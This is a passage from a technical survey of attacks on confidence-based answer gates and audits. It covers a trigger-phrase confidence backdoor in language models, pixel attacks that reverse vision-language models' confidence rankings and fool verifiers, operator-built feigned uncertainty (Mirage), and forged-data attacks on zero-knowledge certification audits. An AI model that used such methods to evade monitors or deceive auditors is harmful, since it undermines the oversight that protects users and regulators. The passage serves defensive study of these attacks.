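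Proving that a gate meets the target also takes data. Suppose the target risk is 10%, the operator wants 90% confidence, and the gate makes no errors on the calibration data. Hoeffding's bound, the simplest of Kotte's three, then needs 150 released answers, while Bernstein's, which uses the observed variance, needs 71. The third treats each calibration answer as a bet that the risk is below the target, and certifies the threshold once the imaginary winnings are large enough. It needs at least 49. The binomial bound from the second section needs only 22, but it works only when answers are marked right or wrong, with no partial credit.

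Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, with targets between 5% and 20%. The three bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 of them, so even the best failed to certify almost nine in ten. With a target of 40%, more combinations passed, but still only 28% of those for extracting names, 13% for factual questions and 19% for multiple choice.

The certificates also require future questions to resemble the calibration questions. With no attacker involved, Kotte moved thresholds from one data set to another in 16 cases where the average loss exceeded the target. The released answers missed the target in 14 of them. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each answer, didn't fix this at any of the seven step sizes tried.

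### The 2024 confidence backdoor

In an early attack on language models' confidence, *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. For those questions, they trained the models to give all the options more equal probabilities while keeping the original answer slightly ahead. The trigger could be as inconspicuous as writing "The answer is" in place of "Answer:".

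The attack counted as successful if it raised uncertainty by any amount. With a short text as the trigger, it succeeded on 100% of questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. On medical questions, the rate for one model, Mistral-7B, was 57.2%. Because the attack only lowers confidence, it affects a gate by forcing it to abstain.

### Reversing confidence while every word stays the same

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that changes only the image, not the model. They tested four openly available vision-language models on three collections of questions about images, using 1,000 questions for each model and collection, half of which the model had answered correctly and half wrongly.

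The attacker has white-box access and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The model's answer must stay byte-for-byte the same. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on image classifiers had the same aim, but it had to preserve only one label rather than a whole text.

The attack uses projected gradient descent to lower the model's confidence in correct answers and raise it in wrong ones. The model then generates its answer again from the altered image, and the researchers discard the question if the answer has changed at all. They discarded only 41 of 12,000 questions. If the attack found no harmful change that preserved the answer, they kept the original image, which makes the reported damage smaller.

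They attacked seven confidence signals:

- the probability of the answer's tokens;
- two hidden-state probes, one read just before the model answers (called P(IK), for "I know") and one read at the end of the answer (SAPLMA);
- two versions of a score that measures how stable the answer is when the model's internal state changes slightly;
- a combination of the individual signals;
- a probe restricted to the internal directions that determine the answer.

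The table gives the range over the three question collections. The first two columns of figures are medians over the seven signals, and the last is the median over the two hidden-state probes.

| Model | AUROC without an attack | Attacker knows which answers are correct | Attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.724–0.797 | 0.000–0.016 | 0.291–0.391 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.780–0.795 | 0.000–0.039 | 0.287–0.367 |
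| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.745–0.828 | 0.000–0.020 | 0.304–0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.733–0.774 | 0.008–0.086 | 0.362–0.435 |

An AUROC near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed. The attack was tested on every combination of seven signals, four models and three collections, and it pushed the AUROC below chance in 83 of the 84 cases. The remaining case had an AUROC of 0.520, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

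The changes to the images were small, though people could notice some of them on close inspection. By one measure of perceptual difference, the changes were about as large as those caused by cropping two pixels and resizing.

### An attacker who doesn't know the right answers

The figures near 0 are a worst case, because the attacker has to know whether each answer is correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker without this knowledge, who lowers the score when the model starts out confident and raises it when the model starts out unsure. They tested this attack on only two of the seven signals, the hidden-state probes, whose AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

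A rough calculation shows why an attacker can succeed by using the model's own confidence to guess which answers are correct. Suppose 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones start with high confidence, and the order within each group is random. The AUROC is then 0.70. If the attack swaps the high and low groups, a correct answer is certain to rank above a wrong one only when the correct answer started low and the wrong one started high, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In another 42% of pairs, both answers are in the same group, and the correct answer still ranks higher in half of those. The new AUROC is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. This attack lowers the AUROC more when the original confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones better.

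### How much the answer fixes

A model's probabilities can change even when every token in its answer stays the same. For example, a token's probability can drop from 0.9 to 0.5 while it remains the most likely token. Perhaps the attack only changes probabilities in this way.

To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited how far the next-token probabilities could move at each position in the answer, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. With a limit of 0.2, the attack on the SAPLMA probe kept 62% of its effect on average and still pushed the AUROC below chance for every model and collection. With a limit of 0.05, it kept 36%, and only four of the twelve AUROCs stayed below chance.

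So part of the effect comes from changes in the token probabilities. The results for Gemma are the best evidence that the rest does not. At a limit of 0.2, texts sampled from Gemma differed no more from its normal output than two normal samples differ from each other, yet 83% to 93% of the attack's effect remained.

### Pairs with the same answer

AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues split these pairs according to whether the two answers have the same text. If $w$ is the share of pairs with the same text, then

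$$A=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{different}},$$

where $A$ is the overall AUROC and the other two terms are the AUROC within each kind of pair. This is exact, because it only regroups the pairs.

The split is useful because some answers are correct more often than others. If a model is usually right when it says "yes", a signal can get a good AUROC by scoring every "yes" higher than every "no", without using the image at all. This shortcut doesn't work within pairs that share an answer, so the signal has to contain other information. The signals did contain some, since their average AUROC on these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.81 without an attack.

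The only case above chance was the probe restricted to answer directions, used with Molmo on POPE, a collection whose answers are "yes" or "no". There, 52.5% of pairs shared an answer. The attack left an AUROC of 0.567 on those pairs and 0.467 on the others, and the average weighted by each group's share of pairs is the overall 0.520. Molmo's answers varied more on the other two collections, where only 5% to 7% of pairs shared an answer. The overall AUROC was 0.25 and 0.29 on these collections because nearly all of it came from pairs with different answers.

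Results were more hopeful for longer answers. When the models wrote explanations, typically 77 to 97 tokens long for three of them, no two answers were the same. The two hidden-state probes still fell below chance on Gemma and Molmo, to between 0.38 and 0.43, but on InternVL and LLaVA they fell only from 0.62–0.70 without an attack to 0.58–0.62. Token likelihood collapsed on all four models. The researchers have no explanation for why InternVL and LLaVA resisted the attack, since model size, architecture and answer length don't account for it.

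### Retraining the probes

Khanmohammadi and colleagues then trained new probes to give the same score before and after an attack, trying four strengths of this training for each model and collection. No probe met both of their criteria for success, which were to be more informative than the answer's text alone on ordinary images and to keep an AUROC above 0.55 under attack.

On Gemma with POPE, the probe with the weakest training had an AUROC of 0.865 on ordinary images and 0.061 under attack. The strongest training changed these to 0.629 and 0.385, so the probe became much less useful on ordinary images and was still worse than chance under attack. The attempt that came closest to working, on LLaVA with POPE, reached 0.755 on ordinary images and 0.536 under attack.

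A probe only reads the model's internal outputs, and the attacker moves those outputs by changing the image. A probe that ignores the directions in which they move also loses the information about correctness that those directions carry. The methods in the section on training could change the underlying network as well. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not try that, and they trained most of their probes against a weaker attack than the one they used to test them, so their result doesn't rule out a better defence.

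### Separate verifiers

The operator could instead use another model to check the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested twelve pairs of answering model and verifier, and gave the attacker increasing access to the verifier. They could calculate the verifier's gradients exactly in nine of the pairs. The table gives the verifier's average AUROC.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | All 12 pairs | 9 pairs with exact gradients |
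|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None (the attack targets the answering model) | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Sees only the decision | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Sees the score | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| White-box | 0.287 | 0.223 |

A verifier improves on the answering model's own confidence signal when the attacker has no access to the verifier. On images that lowered the model's own signal to about 0.05, the verifier still scored 0.57. But it scored only 0.655 without an attack, below the typical internal signal, so the operator gives up some accuracy on ordinary queries for this protection.

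Keeping the verifier secret may not be enough, because a user who sees whether the gate released an answer learns the verifier's decision. An attacker with only this information could flip about half of the decisions, but the first flip took a median of 132 queries against the strongest verifier and 52 to 63 against weaker ones. Limiting repeated queries with similar images would make this attack much harder. Hiding the score also helps, since attackers who saw it did considerably more damage on average.

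### When a gate is worse than no gate

To measure the effect on decisions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a gate from the combined signal. They set its threshold so that it released 10% of wrong answers on ordinary images, then kept it fixed. In the worst case, InternVL on POPE, the attack caused the gate to release 84.8% of the wrong answers. That attack targeted the token probabilities, and one that targeted the gate's score directly reached 89.4%. The paper describes these figures both as shares of all wrong answers and as shares of those the gate had previously withheld.

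This example uses the first meaning and the same costs as before, 100 for an error and 5 for a review. It assumes that 1,000 queries arrive, that the attacker alters every image and knows which answers are correct, and that InternVL keeps its normal 89.5% accuracy on POPE. The paper reports that 65.4% of the answers released under attack would then be correct. From this and the other reported accuracies, one can estimate how many correct answers the gate releases.

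| | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released | Sent to review | Accuracy of released answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 895 | 105 | 0 | 89.5% | 10,500 |
| Gate, no attack | 260 | 11 | 729 | 96% | 4,745 |
| Gate under attack | 168 | 89 | 743 | 65% | 12,615 |

The attacked gate releases fewer wrong answers than no gate would, because a gate can only withhold answers. It is still worse than no gate because it also withholds most of the correct answers. The released answers are less accurate as a group, and the operator pays for 743 reviews that prevent only 16 errors. The attacked gate would be cheaper than no gate if a review cost less than about 2.15. People may also trust its answers more because they have passed a check.

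Released answers were less accurate with the attacked gate than with no gate for 8 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, and for all 12 when the attack targeted the gate directly.

Few attackers control every image. Suppose 980 of the 1,000 queries are ordinary and an attacker sends the other 20, all of which the model gets wrong. If the gate releases 17 of those 20 wrong answers, its selective risk is about 9.7%, compared with 12.3% without a gate. The gate still helps the operator on average, but it withholds only 3 of the wrong answers to the attacker's queries.

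### Defences and signals that remain untested

The attack requires access to the answering model's parameters, and altered images made for one model did not work on another. Heavy JPEG compression (quality 50) reduced the range over which the attacker could move the score by between a quarter and two-thirds. Averaging over random noise seemed to help until the attacker took it into account, though these tests covered only some of the models.

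Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack semantic entropy, which was among the best signals in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Semantic entropy might do better than the signals that Khanmohammadi and colleagues broke. At the limit where Gemma's sampled texts were indistinguishable from normal, the SAPLMA probe's ranking was already reversed, but semantic entropy would presumably have barely changed because it depends only on what those samples mean. But an attacker who targeted semantic entropy would not have to respect that limit. They could try to make all the samples agree, as Ledda and colleagues did with the networks in an ensemble, and would only need to keep the returned answer the same.

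## When the operator manipulates the uncertainty

Most of the attacks discussed so far come from outside the system. The operator can withhold correct answers much more easily because it trains the model. Suppose a lender doesn't want to serve a certain group of applicants. A regulator might notice if the lender rejected them openly. *Confidential Guardian* describes a less visible method, in which the lender trains its model to report low confidence for that group so that the gate abstains. The applicants then face a long review or demands for more documents, and many give up.

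A gate can abstain more often on groups that the training data underrepresent, even if the lender hasn't manipulated it. A difference in abstention rates between groups therefore wouldn't prove that the lender is cheating. An auditor has to find out whether the model's low confidence is justified.

### Building doubt into a network

The paper first argues that this manipulation is possible for any feedforward network. The lender can choose a box-shaped region of inputs, such as applicants aged 25 to 35 with incomes between 20,000 and 30,000. It can then add neurons that leave the logits unchanged outside the region and add chosen non-negative constants to them inside it.

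The proof constructs these neurons. For each feature, some neurons give a positive output only above the lower limit, and others only below the upper limit. Another neuron adds the two outputs and subtracts enough that its own output is positive only when the feature lies between the limits. Further neurons carry this signal to the output layer and scale it to the chosen constants. (The outputs of a ReLU network can't jump, so strictly the constants have to fade in over a thin band at the edge of the region.)

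Suppose a model assigns an applicant logits of 4 for "repays" and 0 for "defaults", which gives a confidence of 0.98. Adding 3.8 to the second logit reduces the gap to 0.2 and the confidence to 0.55. The answer is still "repays", but a gate with a threshold of 0.95 now withholds it.

This construction is clumsy because everyone in the region gets the same constants. An applicant with logits of 2 and 0 would end up with 2 and 3.8, which changes the answer to "defaults". Finer control takes more neurons, so the practical version of the attack, Mirage, uses training instead.

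### Mirage

The lender trains and calibrates an ordinary model, then trains it further with a loss that depends on whether the applicant is in the targeted group:

$$L(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\log p_y(x) & \text{outside the group}\\[2pt] \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,t\big) & \text{inside the group.}\end{cases}$$

Outside the group, the loss is the usual cross-entropy. Inside it, the loss pulls the model's softmax values $p(x)$ towards a target distribution $t$ that is nearly even but favours the true label $y$. Stutz and colleagues used the same kind of mixture to make a model unsure about attacked images, so an operator can abuse a gate with a training method meant to protect one. Here the bias towards the true label is a fixed number $\varepsilon$, so with $K$ labels the true one has target probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)/K$.

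With two labels and a bias of 0.1, the correct label gets a probability of 0.55 and the other gets 0.45. The model still gives the right answer, but its confidence is far below 0.95.

The lender has two reasons to keep the label correct. It can still use the model to predict who would repay, and an audit that checks only accuracy won't detect the manipulation.

The lender can define the group by a rule, such as an age limit, or by examples. It can also spread the doubt over only a few plausible wrong labels, which might look more natural than spreading it over all of them. A version for models that predict a number raises the predicted variance instead.

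The researchers tested Mirage on five data sets. The last column of the table shows the confidence that the target distribution assigns to the correct label.

| Data and task | Targeted group | Share of data | Overall accuracy, before and after | Accuracy in the group, before and after | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, three classes | A rectangle inside one class | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 100%, 100% | 0.43 |
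| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | Willows, within the class "trees" | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.19 |
| UTKFace, age group from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.22 |
| Credit, whether a loan will be repaid | Under 35, credit score below 600, wanting a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.60 |
| Adult, whether income exceeds $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.55 |

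Accuracy hardly changed, even within the targeted groups. Those groups' confidence scores clustered around the target value and overlapped little with everyone else's, by 0.02 to 0.19 on a scale where 1 means the two distributions are identical.

The bias towards the true label is essential, because without it an accuracy audit would easily catch the manipulation. With $\varepsilon=0$, the model's accuracy fell to 6% on willows, 9% on white men and 51% on the targeted loans, about what guessing would achieve.

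### Proving calibration without showing the model

Under Mirage, the model is right far more often in the targeted group than its confidence scores indicate, and an auditor could detect this by checking calibration on labelled data. But the lender won't hand over its model, and if it only reports scores, the auditor can't tell whether they came from that model.

A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem. It lets one party convince another that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else about that information. In a common illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. They hide the balls behind their back, choose whether to swap them, and ask a friend if they did. A friend who sees the colours is always right, while one who is bluffing has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.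 The colour-blind person becomes convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

Confidential Guardian, the defence proposed along with Mirage, uses such proofs in five steps:

1. The auditor provides a reference set of labelled examples.
2. The lender makes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This works like a sealed envelope, because the auditor can't see the model and the lender can't exchange it for another.
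3. The lender runs the model on every reference example and proves that the committed model produced the resulting softmax values.
4. It assigns each example to a bin by its top softmax value. For each bin, it adds up the number of examples, their confidence scores and the correct answers, and proves that it did so correctly. The totals remain secret.
5. It proves whether accuracy and average confidence differ by at most a public tolerance $\alpha$ in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

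The protocol prevents the lender from changing a number halfway through by giving each side part of a check. For a secret number $x$, the lender holds $x$ and a tag $M$, while the auditor holds two random keys, $k$ and $\Delta$, such that

$$M = k+\Delta x.$$

If $x=7$, $k=5$ and $\Delta=3$, the tag is 26. To pass off $x$ as 8, the lender would need the tag 29, which it can't compute without knowing $\Delta$. Real keys are far too large to guess. If two numbers have valid tags, the sum of the tags is valid for the sum of the numbers, so adding up the numbers in a bin takes little computation. The researchers chose calibration error partly because it consists mostly of such sums.

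The time and communication needed for the proof depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, the proof for the loan model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 MB of communication per example, or about an hour and 25 GB for the 9,000 reference examples. For the face model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 GB per photograph, or about 18 days and 6 TB for 4,741 photographs. They suggest spreading the computation over several machines or using smaller reference sets.

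### What an average can hide

Suppose 2% of cases belong to the targeted group. The model assigns these cases a confidence of 0.55 but gets 95% of them right, a gap of 40 points. If all other scores are perfectly calibrated, the mean calibration error is 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points. This is lower than for every unmanipulated model in the next table. An auditor who looked only at the average would think this lender's model was unusually well calibrated.

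Confidential Guardian therefore checks each bin separately. In the table, the gap in the group is the group's accuracy minus the target confidence. All figures are in percentage points.

| Data | Mean calibration error, honest model | Mean calibration error after Mirage | Gap in the group | Error in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 3.3 | 9.1 | 57 | 37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.6 | 18.2 | 73 | 58 |
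| UTKFace | 6.7 | 17.3 | 40 | 33 |
| Credit | 0.9 | 2.9 | 34 | 11 |
| Adult | 1.1 | 2.3 | 21 | 9 |

The error in the targeted bin stands out on every data set, but it is always smaller than the gap in the targeted group, probably because the bin also contains other people about whom the model is unsure. Suppose 200 targeted applicants and 600 others all score 0.55, and the model is right for 95% of the targeted applicants and 55% of the others. Accuracy in the bin is then 65%, so a gap of 40 points in the group shrinks to 10 in the bin. A lender could exploit this by choosing a target confidence that many other applicants already have.

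The mean error on CIFAR-100 rose by 11.6 points, more than changes to the willow scores alone can explain. Willows make up 1% of the images, so changing only their scores could raise the mean error by at most 2 points. The extra training probably changed the scores of many other images too. A lender who avoided this side effect would be harder to catch by checking the mean error.

### Manipulation that a calibration check can miss

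The tolerance is hard to set. The researchers suggest that an auditor might allow a mean calibration error of 1 to 3 points. Three of the five honest models averaged more than 3 points, so each must have had at least one bin above 3 points and would have failed an audit that applied that tolerance to every bin. The researchers accept that miscalibration can be innocent and treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further. But an auditor who raises the tolerance to let honest models pass also allows larger errors from dishonest ones.

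A lender doesn't need to lower confidence all the way to 0.55. With two labels and $\varepsilon=0.8$, the target is 0.90, which is still below a threshold of 0.95. In tests with that setting, the error in the targeted bin was only 4.2 points for loans and 4.9 for incomes. The researchers argue that weaker manipulation is less useful to the lender because the group's scores then overlap more with everyone else's (the overlap was 0.49 for loans). This matters less for a gate that withholds every answer scoring below a fixed threshold, though the overlap does mean the lender would also turn away some applicants it wanted.

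The lender could even pass with a tolerance of zero. Suppose the model is right for 99% of the 200 applicants in group A and 81% of the 200 in group B. An honest model would give them scores of 0.99 and 0.81, and the gate would release the answers for group A. A dishonest lender gives all 400 a score of 0.90. Calibration only requires a score to match the average accuracy of the answers that receive it. The model is right for exactly 90% of the 400 applicants, so the bin is perfectly calibrated, but the gate withholds every answer.

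The auditor could catch this by running the same proof on each group separately, which would show a gap of 9 points for group A. Rabanser discusses calibration within subgroups, known as multicalibration, in connection with how well scores rank answers, and it seems equally relevant here. But the auditor has to think of the right groups, and a lender can choose a group as specific as the young home improvers in the loan experiment.

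### The reference set has to include the affected people

Confidential Guardian measures calibration only on the reference examples. Mirage became harder to detect on every data set as the researchers removed more of the targeted group from the reference set. Slight underconfidence remained even after they removed the whole group, probably because Mirage also lowers confidence for similar inputs.

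The zero-knowledge proof can't help with this, because it establishes only that the committed model produced these scores for these examples. It is just as valid if the examples are unrepresentative. If the targeted group makes up 0.1% of applicants, a random reference set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Large models make the problem worse. At 333 seconds per image, one laptop can process about 260 images a day, of which only two or three would be willows. Using a smaller reference set to save time therefore weakens the audit.

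The researchers also describe a version in which the provider supplies the reference set and keeps it secret. This requires fewer resources, but a dishonest lender could leave out the people it targets, so it suits only providers the auditor already trusts.

An applicant also needs to know that the lender is using the model that passed. The lender could prove this for each decision by running the model under the same commitment, which would take about as much computation as one reference example. The proof should also cover the threshold. Otherwise the lender could use the model that passed but require 0.95 confidence for most applicants and 0.99 for those it wants to avoid.

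### The July 2026 attacks on model certification

A provider that sees an auditor's reference set too early can fool the auditor, even if the set is perfectly representative. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) presents attacks on audits that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. The attacks exploit the assumption that a model which passes on the audit data will behave the same way on new data, and they don't break the proofs themselves.

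Their running example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an audit of accuracy. It uses a decision tree, which sorts each claim by a series of questions about its features until it reaches a leaf, and the leaf gives the answer. The insurer knows the audit data in advance and forges its training data:

1. It includes every audit example with the correct label.
2. For each feature of each audit example, it adds two near copies, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value. It labels both "deny".
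3. It trains the tree honestly until every leaf contains only one label.

With 1,000 audit examples and 10 features, this adds 20,000 forged examples. The resulting tree is right about every audit example and denies every claim that isn't almost identical to one of them. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region, so an "approve" leaf containing both an audit example and a more distant claim would also contain one of the near copies between them, which the insurer labelled "deny".

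Because the insurer carries out the training correctly, a proof of correct training doesn't expose the fraud. Comparing the training data with the audit data may not expose it either, because the insurer can add extra copies of the audit examples until the averages match closely enough to pass a standard statistical test.

In one experiment, a decision tree had over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. A similar attack on fairness produced trees that treated men and women almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible afterwards. The evidence for neural networks is weaker. On US employment data, Luck and colleagues report average accuracy of 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on held-out data, and call these results preliminary.

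They examined nine published systems and found that six were at least partly vulnerable, each under particular conditions. Three of these, zkCNN, ezDPS and a 2020 system for decision trees by Zhang and others, can prove a model's accuracy on a data set. They are vulnerable if the data set is public, and their designers mention using public data sets. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a decision tree is fair on the provider's own training data, so it fails if the provider commits to forged data. Its designers assume the provider won't do this. P2NIA lets the provider supply the audit data and doesn't use cryptographic proofs.

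Confidential-DPproof, the sixth, certifies differential privacy, which adds noise during training so no single person's record has much influence on the model. The attack doesn't need audit data. The provider puts several copies of a chosen record into the training set, which gives that person more influence than the noise was meant to hide.

Luck and colleagues rate the other three as resilient. A 2022 system by Kang and others makes the provider commit to its model before the client reveals the test data. FairProof issues a separate certificate for each customer's query and needs no audit set. OATH checks fairness on the queries customers send, although its initial check is vulnerable if the provider chooses the data.

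### Whether Confidential Guardian is exposed

The nine systems that Luck and colleagues tested do not include Confidential Guardian or any other audit of calibration, so nobody has shown that these attacks break it. But its protocol makes the reference set public and lets the auditor reveal it before the lender's commitment. The Confidential Guardian researchers recognise that data the provider hasn't seen is valuable but note that it may cost more to collect.

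If the lender sees the reference set first, it may be able to cheat by extending the paper's own construction. In the earlier example, the lender added 3.8 to the "defaults" logit of everyone in the targeted region. It could also put a tiny box around each reference applicant in that region and add 3.8 to the "repays" logit there. Adding the same number to both logits leaves the softmax values unchanged, so the reference applicants would keep their honest scores and the model would pass with a valid proof. Nearly everyone else in the region would still have their answers withheld.

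Luck and colleagues propose changing the order so that the provider commits to its model first, the auditor then draws fresh examples, and they run the proof last. The model can't depend on the examples because the auditor draws them after the provider has committed. For audits of accuracy, they calculate that 10,000 fresh examples are enough to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 0.1%, if the auditor accepts a margin of 4 points between models that should pass and models that should fail.

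The same kind of bound implies that an auditor would need about 400 examples in a bin to measure its calibration error to within 10 points with similar certainty. If 2% of applicants fall into that bin, the auditor needs about 20,000 applicants in total, which would take a little over two hours for the loan model. An audit of this size would detect a 40-point gap but not a 4-point one.

The auditor also needs new data for every audit, because each audit reveals its reference set to the provider. This is particularly difficult in lending, because it can take years to find out whether someone repays a loan, and there is no repayment outcome for applicants who never got one. If the gate has been turning a group away for years, the auditor may have very few labelled examples of the people it most needs to check.
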